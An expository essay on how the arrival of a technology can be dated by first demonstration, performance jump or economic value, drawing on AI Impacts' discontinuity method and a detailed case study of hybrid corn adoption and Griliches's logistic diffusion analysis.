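# First Demonstration, Performance Jump and Economic Value: Three Measures of Suddenness in the History of Technology

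## Three ways to date the arrival of a technology

Engineers tend to date a technology's arrival to the day a device first worked, record keepers to the year it beat the old speed or height record by a wide margin, and economists to the years when it became profitable. These dates can be decades apart, and the same technology can look abrupt by one measure and gradual by another. The choice of measure therefore matters to anyone who uses the past to judge how suddenly a future technology might arrive. The research group AI Impacts, for example, assembled the historical cases in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) to judge whether AI performance is likely to jump.

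The first laser, in 1960, did not make a spot bright enough to photograph for publication, according to Korzekwa (2022) in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*. AI Impacts found only one sudden leap in the maximum intensity of artificial light, and it came in the 1940s with the argon flash, a lamp driven by explosives. Surgeons carried out successful laser eye surgery within 18 months of the first laser, though a first operation is still a long way from a large benefit to medicine. The laser therefore dates to 1960 as a working device, but it did not bring a sudden leap in brightness, and the date of its value depends on how much benefit one wants to see.

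Three terms distinguish these dates. A first demonstration is the first time a device or method does what its makers intended, however badly. A performance jump is a rise in a measured quality, such as yield, speed or explosive power, well above what its past trend predicted. Value arrival is the period in which a technology brings significant economic or military benefit. This benefit builds up over years, so value arrival has a length as well as a starting date.

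### Lag and abruptness

People who call a technology "slow" may mean that there was a long lag between two of the events, such as the first working device and the first large benefits. Or they may mean that one of the events was itself drawn out, as when the benefits take decades to reach most users after they first appear. Either can happen without the other. For example, a technology can stay in laboratories for forty years and then spread through an industry in five.

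Two recent studies of diffusion, the spread of a technology among those who could use it, measure different parts of this process. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) estimated the adoption lag, the delay between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country, for 31 technologies in 139 countries. The lag averaged 41 years, falling from 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to 15 for those from after 2000. In *Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries*, Greene, Gidden and colleagues (2026) measured how long a technology took to spread from 10% to 90% of its eventual level. The median speed across 1,750 national data series corresponds to 27.5 years. In their data, the typical duration fell from 44 years for the oldest technology (1743) to 7.2 years for the newest (2011).

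Both numbers have shrunk, but a fall in one does not imply a fall in the other. The second may also have shrunk less than it appears. A technology from 2011 that is spreading slowly has not yet produced enough data to fit a curve, so the recent cases probably lean towards technologies that spread quickly.

### What a first demonstration can tell

Every first demonstration is abrupt by definition, because it is a step from "does not work" to "works". Calling it sudden therefore adds nothing. A first demonstration is informative only when compared with the near misses that came before it and with what people who knew the field expected.

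Near misses before a first success show how large a step that success was. If several teams had fallen short by a little less each year, the successful team made one more small improvement, which took a steadily rising quantity (such as range, purity or power) past the minimum for the task. If nobody had come close, the same success implies a much larger change. Whether an attempt counts as a near miss or a success also depends on what one takes its makers' purpose to be. In Korzekwa's account, the first apparatus for purifying penicillin did not yield enough of the drug to save the first patient. It was a success if its purpose was to purify penicillin, but not yet if its purpose was to cure people.

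Prior expectations show how much the event should have changed informed opinion. Few of the researchers racing to build a laser thought the winning design would work, so they learned a good deal from Maiman's success with it. The teams competing to fly the Atlantic, by contrast, seem to have had no large disagreement about whether or how an aeroplane could do it. Korzekwa found real disagreement among experts about nearly every major advance he looked into, often lasting until the demonstration.

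Korzekwa also found that the first version of a new technology is almost always of very little practical use. His explanation, which is plausible, is that people trying to reach a milestone first will improve the one or two qualities it requires and neglect the others. For example, designers rebuilding a bomber to cross an ocean need range and can give up its capacity to carry bombs. We should therefore normally expect a lag between demonstration and value. The clearest exception he knows is the atomic bomb, whose makers had to solve many practical problems before their first test. Korzekwa drew these patterns from technologies that people had already proposed as candidates for sudden progress, and he did not test them statistically. He puts the chance that at least one of his four main claims is mostly wrong at roughly 50%.

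### Measuring a jump in years of progress

Comparing performance jumps in ships, lamps and explosives requires a common unit. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* uses years of progress, the time the earlier trend would have needed to reach the same point.

The procedure starts from a suggestion that some technology advanced suddenly. The researchers collected about ninety of these. They then choose a metric that the technology should have affected and for which figures exist, such as pounds of cotton ginned per person per day, and gather the record values over time. For each new record they estimate the previous rate of progress, which they take to be linear (a constant amount each year) or exponential (a constant percentage each year) unless the data very clearly have some other shape. They divide the new gain by that rate, which turns it into years, and subtract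 the years that really passed since the last record. Whatever remains is the size of the jump. For a linear trend:

jump in years = (new value − last value) / past rate per year − years elapsed

In AI Impacts' example, the last record was 600 units, set five years ago, and progress had been 2 units a year. A new device reaches 800 units. At the old rate, that gain of 200 units would have taken 200 / 2 = 100 years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years.

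For an exponential trend, the calculation uses ratios instead of differences. Suppose the 600 units had been growing by a third of one percent a year, which at that level is also 2 units. Growth from 600 to 800 would then take about 86 years, and the jump comes to about 81 years. The choice between a linear and an exponential trend makes little difference here, but it matters a great deal when the new value is many times the old one, because percentage growth compounds.

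Some of the smaller rules shape the results:

- A point needs at least two earlier ones, since otherwise there is no trend to compare it with.
- The past rate is the average between the first and last points of the chosen stretch, with no line of best fit.
- In doubtful cases the researchers lean towards an exponential trend, but they treat a curve that does not bend upwards as linear.
- When progress speeds up, they start a new and faster trend only at the third point, so the second of two quick advances can also register as a jump.
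- A long stall followed by a catch-up does not count. If nothing happens for a hundred years and a hundred years' worth of progress then comes at once, the subtraction leaves zero.

The last rule may surprise a reader who thinks of suddenness as change from one year to the next, because the method measures only how far ahead of schedule a result came. Anyone who lived through that century would have called its end abrupt.

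AI Impacts calls a jump of at least ten years a discontinuity. It is moderate if it is between ten and a hundred years, and large if it is a hundred years or more. A discontinuity of any size is also labelled robust if a researcher judges that it departs clearly from a well-established trend. When the earlier data points are few or scattered, the trend is uncertain, so a new point that departs from it is not very surprising. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, did not count the argon flash as robust, although it was a jump of roughly 1,000 years. Nor did she count the Meidum pyramid in Egypt, because it followed the Pyramid of Djoser, which was so much taller than expected that the trend in building heights was no longer clear. Only 20 of the 88 discontinuities in the survey were judged robust. The label is subjective, but it helps separate real jumps from false ones caused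 by gaps in old records.

### How the metric and the trend line change the answer

Any technology affects many metrics, and it may be a sudden jump on some but not on others. For cotton gins, the machines that remove seeds from cotton, AI Impacts lists eight metrics, from output per minute in perfect laboratory conditions to the number of injured workers. Eli Whitney's gin of 1793 was a jump of 10 to 25 years in pounds ginned per person per day. AI Impacts doubts that it was a large jump in the cost of ginning a given value of cotton, but thinks it may have been a moderate one. Two lesser-known gins, from 1747 and 1788, appear to be jumps of more than a thousand years each, but it is more likely that records of the machines in between were lost.

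A metric can also jump when the underlying technology improves gradually. In August 1957, the first successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile, the Soviet R-7, raised the speed at which a military payload could cross the Atlantic by the equivalent of about 500 years of progress. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so its range depends on the speed it reaches early on. Grace calculates that it must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the ocean. Slower rockets fell short and so did not enter the record. The first to get across was therefore bound to beat every aircraft by a huge margin, however steadily rockets had been improving. In this threshold effect, gradual improvement in one quality causes a jump in another once it passes a minimum. Grace points out that an observer who followed rocket speeds could have forecast the jump. Specialists may therefore have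 expected a jump of centuries on the chosen metric, and may have been surprised by events that it doesn't register.

The size of a discontinuity in years of progress depends on the trend line as well as the metric, so the figure means little unless both are given. The land speed record contains no discontinuity when measured against one straight line through all the records, but it contains four, of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years, when the history is split into several straight stretches. The speeds are the same in both cases, but the researcher's view of how quickly a driver in the 1960s should have expected the record to rise is different. The choice of trend line matters even more for ship size. The steamship Great Eastern was some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, a curve that climbs towards infinity at a finite date.

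### Value and the logistic curve

Most of the metrics in the AI Impacts survey measure what the group calls features, which are qualities that are good to have but fall well short of the whole purpose of the activity, such as the size of a ship. Few come close to measuring a technology's value net of its costs. Dating when a technology became valuable therefore requires other data, and economists have mostly used the share of potential users who have adopted it.

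Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, set the pattern for this work. Zvi Griliches, then a doctoral student in economics at the University of Chicago, had figures for the percentage of corn acreage that farmers in each American state planted with hybrid seed, year by year. The figures rose slowly, then fast, then slowly again. He summarised each state's history with a logistic curve:

P = K / (1 + e^−(a+bt))

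P is the percentage in use at time t. K is the ceiling that P approaches, which may be well below 100%. The slope b sets how steep the curve is, and a sets its position in time. The growth rate is proportional both to current use and to the gap between current use and the ceiling, so the curve rises slowly at first, is steepest at half the ceiling and then flattens out.

Because the curve never reaches zero, it has no starting date, so Griliches used the date at which P reached 10% of its ceiling. He reasoned that by then the seed was past the experimental stage and on sale in commercial quantities. He checked this choice against official yield trials by also dating each area from the first year in which hybrids clearly outyielded the older varieties. The two methods put the areas in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.93), with the yield-trial date coming about two years earlier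 on average.

The length of the rise follows from the formula. Rearranged, with ln for the natural logarithm, it reads:

ln(P / (K − P)) = a + bt

At 10% of the ceiling the fraction on the left is 0.1/0.9, whose logarithm is about −2.2, so t = (−2.2 − a)/b. At 90% the fraction is 0.9/0.1, its logarithm is about +2.2, and t = (2.2 − a)/b. Subtracting the earlier date from the later one gives:

10–90 time = 4.4/b

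Adoption takes 4.4 years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling when the slope b is 1, and 8.8 years when b is 0.5. Griliches (1960) gave 4 and 8 years for these slopes in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, because there he counted from 12% to 88%.

The 10–90 time depends on neither a nor K. Changing a alone shifts the whole curve earlier or later, which alters the lag but not the abruptness. The absence of K is more of a drawback, because a technology that climbs quickly to a ceiling of 30% has the same 10–90 time as one that climbs just as quickly to 100%, although the second has reached more than three times as many users.

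The curve describes a rise without explaining it. Griliches treated it as a summary, a somewhat more refined kind of average, and later noted that time in the logistic is essentially exogenous. The equation has no terms for profits, prices or better seed. Those have to be added afterwards to explain why one place has a higher b or an earlier origin than another.

### Yardsticks of value

The share of users is the easiest measure to compare across technologies, but it leaves out how much each person or firm uses them. A firm with one computer and a firm with a thousand both count as adopters. Fink and colleagues call the share of adopters the extensive margin and the amount of use the intensive margin. They report earlier research in which the diffusion curve usually lost its logistic shape once the intensive margin was included, and they estimate that developing economies use the technologies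 they have adopted about half as intensively as advanced economies do. Griliches avoided part of the problem by counting acres instead of farmers, since almost no farmer planted all his corn land with hybrid seed the first time he tried it. Even a full measure of use does not show how much better off users are than they would have been with the next best alternative.

Price comes closer to measuring economic value. If the same good becomes much cheaper, buyers have gained. But price series miss improvements that nobody charges for. Grace found that penicillin was not much more effective against syphilis than the earlier drug when patients took the earlier drug. Its great advantage was that the treatment was far less terrible to undergo, which a price per cure leaves out. Price also can't measure the gain from a service that nobody could buy before, because there is no earlier price to compare.

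The output of a farm, an industry or a whole economy includes benefits to people who never use the technology, but many other things affect it too. American cotton production was already growing extremely fast before Whitney's gin and continued on the same path afterward. The totals alone do not show whether the gin had little effect or sustained a boom that would otherwise have slowed. Output can also respond late for reasons outside the technology itself. Motor cars could not change much until there were roads, filling stations and repair shops, which economists call complementary investments.

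Military effect is the hardest of the four to measure, because wars are few and each has many causes. Technical records are a poor substitute. In 1918 the German army's Paris Gun sent shells about 25 miles into the air. The previous record known to AI Impacts was around one mile, and the group counts the difference as a jump of 227 years in altitude. The gun could shell Paris from 75 miles away, but its payload was small, its barrel needed frequent replacement, and it was only accurate enough to hit a city-sized target. According to the account that Grace cites, the Germans built it to break the morale of the Parisians, an effect that counting destroyed buildings would not measure.

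## Hybrid corn: when it first worked and how much it raised yields

Griliches fitted his curves to acreage figures that begin in 1933, when farmers planted hybrid seed on about 0.1% of American corn land. By then, geneticists had known how to make hybrid corn for 25 years. Much of the delay came from the way corn reproduces, which made the first hybrid seed too expensive to sell.

### How breeders make hybrid seed

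A corn plant sheds pollen from the tassel at its top and forms kernels on ears lower down. When the wind carries the pollen, many different plants can fertilize the kernels on one ear. Before hybrids, all farmers grew this "open-pollinated" corn and saved seed from the best-looking ears. They could improve visible traits this way, but they barely raised yields.

Inbreeding gives the breeder control over both parents. The breeder puts a plant's pollen on its own silks, grows the seed and repeats this for four or more generations, keeping the best plants each time, until the line breeds true. Inbreeding also makes the plants lose size, vigour and yield. Crossing two unrelated inbred lines restores the vigour in one generation, an effect called hybrid vigour or heterosis. Crow (1998), in *90 Years Ago*, attributes it mainly to harmful genes that do damage only when a plant inherits two copies.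 Inbreeding pairs these genes up, and a cross usually supplies a sound copy from the other parent.

This explains why hybrids recover, but not why the best of them yield more than the open-pollinated corn their parents came from. As Crow recounts, the statistician R. A. Fisher attributed the extra yield to selection among crosses. An outstanding plant in an ordinary field can't be reproduced exactly, because its offspring mix its genes with those of its neighbours. But a cross between two inbred lines can be, so a breeder who finds one excellent cross among thousands can supply it to every farmer in the area.

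A single cross is the offspring of two inbred lines. Its seed grows on a stunted inbred plant, which bears few kernels, and these were often the wrong size for planting machines. Donald F. Jones, at the Connecticut Agricultural Experiment Station, solved this problem with a double cross, which uses four inbred lines. The breeder crosses A with B and C with D, and then crosses the two vigorous hybrids with each other. The seed that farmers buy therefore grows on a hybrid plant, which bears many more kernels than an inbred one. Double-cross plants are a little less uniform than single crosses, but they yield more than open-pollinated corn.

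Finding good double crosses took an enormous number of trials. Twenty inbred lines can make 190 single crosses but 14,535 double crosses. The breeder M. T. Jenkins found a shortcut, which was to estimate the yield of (A × B) × (C × D) from four single crosses:

predicted yield = (AC + AD + BC + BD) / 4

The method works because each double-cross plant inherits one copy of each gene from A or B and the other from C or D, so on average it resembles the four crosses A×C, A×D, B×C and B×D. Breeders could therefore test 190 combinations instead of 14,535.

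Farmers have to buy new hybrid seed every year to keep the benefit, because seed saved from a hybrid crop yields less. Plants in a double-cross field pollinate each other, and at any given gene a quarter of their offspring receive both copies from the same inbred line. If yield falls in proportion, the next crop loses a quarter of the difference between the hybrid and its inbred ancestors. Suppose the hybrid yields 110, open-pollinated corn 100 and the inbred lines 50. Saved seed would then yield 95, less than the open-pollinated corn.

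### Candidates for the first demonstration

George Harrison Shull, a geneticist at the Cold Spring Harbor laboratory in New York, reported in 1908 that his inbred lines had declined and that crosses between them recovered completely. Many of the crosses yielded more than the original variety. In 1909 he set out the procedure that corn breeders later adopted. Charles Darwin had already shown in 1876 that crossing generally strengthens plants, an effect known as hybrid vigour. Shull's new idea was to create weak lines on purpose and then cross them. Edward M. East, who was doing similar experiments in Connecticut, had seen no use in breeding from feeble parents until he heard Shull's report. He then wrote to Shull that he wondered why he had "been so stupid", but he still expected the cost of seed to cancel out the gain in yield.

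Jones's double cross removed that objection. Brown, in *H. A. Wallace and the Development of Hybrid Corn*, dates it to 1917, and Griliches dates it to 1918, when Jones proposed it in print.

The date of the first sale is less certain. In his thesis, Griliches mentions some sales of hybrid seed in Connecticut in 1920, and the USDA Agricultural Research Service names the variety Burr-Leaming as the first commercial double cross. According to Crow, the first sale was a few bushels sold in 1924 by Henry A. Wallace, an Iowa farm editor and plant breeder who later became US Secretary of Agriculture. Sutch (2011), in *The Impact of the 1936 Corn Belt Drought on American Farmers' Adoption of Hybrid Corn*, says that Wallace's hybrid first went on sale in 1925. The McLean County Museum of History's *Working the Land* says that Funk Brothers, an Illinois firm, began selling a double cross in 1922, but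 Sutch says that Wallace's competitors started only in 1928.

These sales were all small. Wallace wrote in March 1925 that nobody had any cross of inbred seed for sale, though he was certain that a revolution would come "within 10 or 15 years". Sutch (2008), in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests, and the Adoption of Hybrid Corn*, recounts that Wallace's hybrids failed to beat the best open-pollinated corn in the Iowa tests in 1921, 1922 and 1923, then took first place in 1924.

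Substantial sales began in the early 1930s. Griliches records that the Iowa and Indiana experiment stations first distributed hybrids in commercial quantities in 1933. The DeKalb Agricultural Association, later one of the largest seed producers, produced its first substantial amount, 14,500 bushels, in 1935. That was enough to plant about 29,000 acres at two acres per bushel.

The lag to value depends heavily on which of these dates one chooses, and also on how much adoption counts as value. In the table, the early date is the year hybrids reached 10% of Iowa's corn acreage, and the late date is roughly when they reached 70% of the nation's.

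| Starting point | Years to 10% of Iowa acreage (1936) | Years to 70% of US acreage (about 1946) |
|---|---|---|
| Shull's crosses, 1908 | 28 | 38 |
| Jones's double cross, 1918 | 18 | 28 |
| Connecticut sales, 1920 | 16 | 26 |
| Wallace's winning hybrid, 1924 | 12 | 22 |
| Commercial quantities, 1933 | 3 | 13 |

The strongest candidate for the first demonstration is 1908, because a demonstration counts however badly the method works. Shull's crosses performed as he said they would, and the high price of the seed was a defect of the method. The case for 1918 is that a breeding method has to produce seed that farmers can afford to plant, which single crosses could not do. Breeders did most of the difficult work before 1933, so counting from that year leaves it out and makes hybrid corn look like a very fast technology. These dates apply to the Corn Belt, the main corn-growing region of the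 Midwest. Breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each area, and Griliches notes that good ones began to appear in the South only in the mid-1940s.

### The advantage in field trials

Griliches took hybrids to yield 15 to 20% more than open-pollinated corn, and Crow gives the same range. The evidence for this range is weak. One of Griliches's sources was a 1940 government pamphlet of plant breeders' estimates, and another was an unpublished manuscript from 1942. A third, from Texas in 1952, relied on experience in other regions. Sutch points out that none of them covered the years when farmers first adopted hybrids.

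Griliches knew the measurements were poor. In his thesis he compared yield data from a farm programme, questionnaires sent to farmers and experiment stations. He found no relationship between the three sets in the states and years he checked, and called the results "very disquieting". To compare areas, he instead relied partly on each area's average yield before hybrids, assuming that the percentage gain was the same everywhere.

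The Iowa tests offer better evidence. A volunteer farmer in each of 12 districts planted several varieties in adjacent fields and cultivated them all in the same way. The average hybrid yielded less than the average open-pollinated variety in only two of the 166 comparisons that Sutch tabulates for 1926 to 1940. But the hybrids' advantage was 9.3% in 1926–33, or about three and a half bushels an acre on Iowa's average yield of 38.2 bushels. It reached 16.1% only in 1937–39. The usual figure therefore fits the late 1930s but is too high for the first hybrids, which is one reason why Sutch doubts that hybrids were profitable before 1936.

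Both periods leave out the severe droughts of 1934 and 1936, when the hybrids' lead widened. That advantage may not have existed outside Iowa. *Yield Performance of Corn under Heat Stress* (Meyers and Rhode, 2020) found that hybrids tolerated heat and drought better than open-pollinated corn in Iowa between 1928 and 1942, but did not find that they were less sensitive to heat in other states or at other times.

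### A small jump and a large change in growth

American corn yields averaged about 25 bushels an acre from 1866 to 1936, with no clear trend. They then began to rise, and averaged 135 bushels in 2000–2002. Some things may have been improving even while yields were flat. Sutch reports that the economic historians Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode explain the flat period as a balance between forces that raised yields and others that lowered them.

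Most of the rise in yields came from growth that continued for decades after farmers switched to hybrids. If every farmer had changed seed at once and gained 15 to 20%, the average would have gone from 25 bushels to 29 or 30 and stayed there. Crow puts the annual gain at almost nothing before hybrids, about one bushel in the double-cross era, and almost two bushels after single crosses began to take over in the 1960s. By then breeders had developed inbred lines that bore enough seed to serve as parents, and single-cross seed had become affordable.

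The national record therefore shows a change in the rate of growth, while the trial plots show a modest jump when hybrid replaced open-pollinated seed. Years of progress are a poor unit for that jump because the earlier trend was so close to zero. A 9% gain on 25 bushels is about 2.25 bushels. That would equal about 22 years of progress if yields had been rising by a tenth of a bushel a year, or 225 years at a hundredth of a bushel a year, and it would be undefined if yields had not been rising at all. The size of any "discontinuity" would depend almost entirely on tiny differences in the earlier trend, which is hard to measure because weather affects each year's yield.

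The second acceleration is also less clear than the first, because growth doubled in bushels but not as a percentage. One bushel a year was 4% growth when yields were 25 bushels. Two bushels a year was only about 2.4% at 84 bushels, the level in 1970 before a leaf blight damaged the crop.

### Seed, fertiliser and machinery

Yields of wheat, cotton, potatoes, barley, tobacco and oats began to rise at about the same time as corn yields, although breeders had no successful commercial hybrids of these crops. Sutch argues that the only common cause is synthetic nitrogen fertiliser, which became much cheaper after chemists learned to make ammonia from the nitrogen in the air. Tractors were also spreading in these years, so fertiliser may not have been the only common cause. But since the other crops improved without hybrids, hybrids cannot explain all of the rise in corn yields. *The political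 economy of hybrid corn*, an article in the magazine Monthly Review, goes further and denies that hybrids produced any special gain, because wheat yields grew by 4.4% a year between 1937 and 1945 and corn yields by only 2.8%. Eight years is a short period for such a comparison, and it cannot show how corn would have done without hybrids.

Researchers have tried to isolate the seed's contribution to higher yields by growing old and new varieties together. Crow describes an experiment, published in 1974, in which W. A. Russell grew preserved seed dating from 1930 to 1970 under the same conditions and attributed 60% or more of the improvement to genetics. Pioneer Hi-Bred, the seed company Wallace had founded, planted 41 of its varieties from 1934 to 1989 alongside a famous open-pollinated one in central Iowa in 1989 and 1990. Yields rose by 1.16 bushels for each year that a variety was newer.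 The national average rose by about 1.7 bushels a year between 1936 and 2002, so on this evidence seed would account for roughly two thirds of the growth.

These trials show that better seed mattered a great deal, but not how much of the yield increase it caused. Breeders developed later hybrids to take up more nitrogen and to stand upright when planted close together. Dense planting required heavy fertilising, and also tractors, because horses need wide paths between the rows. Suppose that new seed alone adds 15 bushels, fertiliser and machinery alone add 20, and all of them together add 80. Seed then accounts for 15 bushels if counted first and 60 if counted last. A trial of old and new seed under modern conditions measures something closer to the second figure. Any single percentage for seed's share should therefore be treated with caution, and Sutch concludes that the yield increase cannot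 be divided among seed, fertiliser and tractors.

Hybrids may have raised yields more through later breeding than through the first switch. Selection had done little for the yield of open-pollinated corn, whereas each new generation of hybrids could improve on the last. Farmers also had to buy fresh seed every year, which gave companies income to pay for research. Wallace claimed that his firm spent more on corn research than the federal department and the state stations combined. The gains were also delayed because many farmers who already had hybrid seed still lacked the machinery to plant it densely enough to get its full yield. Tractors planted only 9% of the corn in the Corn Belt states in 1939 and 44% in 1946.

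## Why hybrid corn spread fast in some states and slowly in others

Iowa farmers planted hybrid seed on 6% of their corn land in 1935 and on 90% of it in 1940. Alabama farmers began more than a decade later and took twice as long to switch. Griliches wrote his 1957 article to explain such differences, and his doctoral thesis of the same year contains the full tables. He attributed most of the differences to profit, arguing that seed companies went first to the areas where they could sell the most seed and that farmers switched fastest where the new seed earned them the most money. Sociologists, economists and an economic historian have since disputed parts of this account.

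### Three numbers for each state

Griliches had the percentage of corn acreage planted with hybrid seed for 31 states and 132 crop reporting districts, the areas, usually nine to a state, for which the Department of Agriculture compiles farm statistics. He summarized adoption in each area with three numbers from a logistic curve: the origin (the date when adoption reached 10% of its ceiling), the slope b and the ceiling K. He estimated K by eye, plotting the percentages on graph paper that turns a logistic curve into a straight line and adjusting K until the points lined up. He then fitted the other two numbers by least squares, using only the years when adoption was between about 5% and 95% of the ceiling.

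The table gives his results for eight states, with the 10–90 time worked out as 4.4/b.

| State | Origin | Slope b | Ceiling K | 10–90 time in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 100% | 4.3 |
| Indiana | 1937 | 0.91 | 100% | 4.8 |
| New York | 1939 | 0.36 | 95% | 12.2 |
| Tennessee | 1943 | 0.34 | 80% | 12.9 |
| Texas | 1944 | 0.55 | 78% | 8.0 |
| Mississippi | 1945 | 0.36 | 60% | 12.2 |
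| Alabama | 1948 | 0.51 | 80% | 8.6 |
| Georgia | 1948 | 0.50 | 80% | 8.8 |

A late start did not always mean a slow climb. Georgia began about nine years after New York and then moved faster.

The 10–90 times understate how much Iowa and Alabama differed, because the ceiling, K, was lower in Alabama. A logistic curve's steepest rise is bK/4 a year, which comes to 25.5 percentage points in Iowa and 10.2 in Alabama. Griliches therefore used bK to compare how quickly farmers in different areas accepted hybrids.

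Griliches's curves fit the data very closely, but some of the smoothness may come from the way officials made the estimates. They relied on questionnaires mailed to farmers, about 70% of which went unanswered, and their instructions amounted to using a growth curve when in doubt. Griliches read the officials' correspondence and concluded that they had given far more weight to the farmers' replies than to the growth curve. The estimates also vary a good deal from year to year and place to place, which supports his conclusion.

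### Where the seed companies went first

Since each growing area needed its own hybrids, Griliches treated the origin as a question about supply. He asked why breeders and seed companies provided suitable seed years earlier in some places than in others.

His main explanation was the size of the market. He measured it as the share of an area's farmland that would eventually be planted with hybrid corn. Executives of the large seed companies told him that a measure like this had guided their decisions. Selling seed was also cheaper where corn covered more of the land. In the Corn Belt, salesmen who went from farm to farm sold almost 90% of the seed. In the South, farms were isolated and each grew little corn, so this method cost too much and farmers had to buy their seed at a store.

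The statistics supported him only in part. Districts with denser corn got hybrids earlier (a correlation of −0.55), but the date was more closely related to how much the local hybrids used inbred lines from the Corn Belt (−0.73). Corn density falls steadily with distance from Iowa, and so does the chance that Iowa's breeding lines will suit the climate. Hybrids would therefore have spread in much the same geographic pattern whether companies were pursuing profit or the seed was simply moving outwards from where it began.

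Griliches tried to separate the two by grouping districts by the year they started, which strengthened the correlation with market density to −0.82. This test is weaker than it looks because it sorts the districts by the outcome he wanted to explain, and averaging within each group hides the exceptions. He also grouped the districts into twelve growing regions based on one seed company's map, which avoids this problem and gave a correlation of −0.69. Once he allowed for when neighbouring regions had started, the estimated effect of market density was a little less than twice its standard error, just short of the usual threshold for significance.

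Two episodes are more persuasive than these correlations. Researchers in New York and Connecticut invented hybrid corn, but companies first sold it on a large scale in the middle of the Corn Belt, where the market was largest. The same thing happened on a smaller scale in south-eastern Pennsylvania, which had more of its land in corn than the surrounding districts and adopted hybrids before any of them.

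Public research also affected when hybrid corn arrived in each area. Griliches credited the early start in Minnesota and Wisconsin to their experiment stations, which had done more corn breeding than the crop's importance in those states would suggest. One Florida district was ahead of all its neighbours because of a single breeder at the state's station. Some states used their police powers to protect local seed companies from outside competition, which could delay hybrid corn's arrival.

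### How quickly farmers switched, and how far

Once good seed was on sale, the speed of adoption depended mostly on farmers. Griliches quotes the rural sociologist Bryce Ryan, who noted that there was too little hybrid seed in the early 1930s for most farmers to plant, but thought that farmers' own decisions had determined how fast it spread. Griliches knew of only local and temporary shortages, so he looked at what farmers stood to gain to explain why adoption curves were steep in some states and shallow in others.

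His main measure of this gain was an area's average yield before hybrids arrived. If hybrids add 15% everywhere, they add 6 bushels an acre where the old yield was 40, but only 2.25 where it was 15. He also used the average corn acreage per farm, because the same gain per acre is worth more to a farmer with more acres.

These two measures accounted for about two thirds of the variation in slope among the states. In the logarithmic version, a state with twice the old yield had a slope about 58% steeper, and a state with twice the corn acreage per farm had one about 23% steeper. Griliches also tried the capital invested per farm, the importance of corn among local crops and an index of living standards. None added anything significant.

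More profit could speed up adoption because it is a stronger incentive. Griliches also thought that farmers would notice a large gain sooner. A farmer who tries a new seed has to separate its effect from those of weather and soil, which vary every year. As a rule of thumb, detecting a difference twice as large takes about a quarter as many trials. Farmers would then have needed fewer seasons to see the gain from hybrids on Iowa's good land than on poor land in Alabama.

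The same two measures accounted for 71% of the variation in ceilings among the states. Some farmers never adopted the higher-yielding seed because a larger crop was not always worth having. Many southern families grew corn only for themselves, their draft animals, a cow and a few chickens, and had almost nowhere to sell a surplus. Hybrids would have let them grow the same amount on less land, but the land saved was often their worst, and some already had idle fields. On the dry western edge of the Corn Belt, yields were so low and uncertain that farmers might not recover the extra cost of the seed.

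### Fast local curves and a slow national curve

The national curve rises much more slowly than Iowa's because the states started at different times. Suppose a country consisted of only Iowa and Alabama, with equal corn acreage in each, and each state followed its fitted curve. The country would reach 10% of its combined ceiling in 1936 and 90% in late 1954. That is a 10–90 time of about 18 years, compared with 4.3 years for Iowa alone and 8.6 for Alabama. The total would hardly have moved for much of the 1940s, because adoption had finished in Iowa and barely begun in Alabama.

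The real country had many more states, with starting dates spread over twelve years, so the national curve was one long climb without distinct pauses. Nationally, hybrids took about 14 years, from 1946 to 1960, to go from 70% of corn acreage to 96.3%. Iowa's fitted curve makes the same rise in about two and a half years. Whether hybrid corn spread abruptly therefore depends partly on the size of the area measured.

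The effect also appears within states. Missouri's slope of 0.57 implies a 10–90 time of 7.7 years, but its three northern districts took less than four years and its south-western district took almost ten. Griliches knew that mixed areas have flatter curves but found no way to correct for this. Mixing does not explain why the South was slow, since each of Alabama's ten districts had a 10–90 time of between 7.6 and 11.3 years.

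### The return on research

In 1958 Griliches estimated that, as of 1955, research on hybrid corn was yielding society a return of at least 700% a year. Sutch cites this figure as an example of the large benefits that people have credited to hybrids.

Griliches added up what public stations and private companies had spent on the research, with interest up to 1955. He then valued the extra corn that farmers grew because of hybrids, subtracted the extra cost of the seed, and converted past and future gains into a yearly amount. Dividing this amount by the accumulated cost gave a return of about seven dollars a year for each dollar of that cost.

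A bank or an investor would instead quote the internal rate of return, the interest rate at which the costs and the gains balance, which was about 35 to 40%. The two figures differ because they treat time differently. At 10% interest, a dollar spent in 1910 counts as 73 dollars by 1955, so a long lag between research and use makes the research look much more expensive.

Even 35% is a very high return, but the estimate depends on how much of the extra corn one credits to hybrid seed, and the evidence on that was poor. Griliches also chose a technology already known to have succeeded, so one can infer little from his figure about the return on agricultural research in general, which includes many projects that produced nothing.

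### Sociologists and the influence of neighbours

Ryan and his colleague Neal Gross studied two Iowa communities in the early 1940s, well before Griliches began his work. According to Meyers and Rhode, Ryan and Gross asked how farmers learned about hybrid seed and how they influenced one another. Younger and better-educated farmers adopted the seed more readily. Ryan and Gross also stressed the importance of drought, which Griliches left out.

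Iowa farmers kept their first trials of hybrid seed small until late in its spread, according to a chart that Griliches reproduced from Ryan's data. After that, first-time users planted more of it, probably because they could see how it had done for other farmers.

Rural sociologists argued with Griliches over these findings in a series of papers. He replied that they were asking a different question. Age, schooling and personality might well decide who in a community adopts hybrid corn first, but he expected these traits to average out in comparisons of whole states. He also claimed that, with a little ingenuity, he could redefine 90% of the "sociological" variables as economic ones.

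He admitted that the two kinds of explanation are hard to separate in his data. Areas with low yields and small corn fields also had poorer and less educated farmers, so slow adoption there could reflect either low profits or the farmers' poverty and lack of education. His best counterexample was the western edge of the Corn Belt, including western Kansas and the Dakotas, where farmers were not especially poor but corn grew badly and hybrids spread slowly. This favours his account, but it is only one region and he did not test it formally.

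Everett Rogers, a leading scholar of diffusion, objected instead that Griliches had ignored how farmers learn from each other. If each farmer who uses hybrids has some chance each year of persuading a neighbour who doesn't, the number of new users depends on how many farmers already use the seed and how many are left to persuade. This produces exactly the logistic curve that Griliches used. The economist Edwin Mansfield published a model of this kind in 1961. The S-shape alone is therefore not evidence that profit drove adoption.

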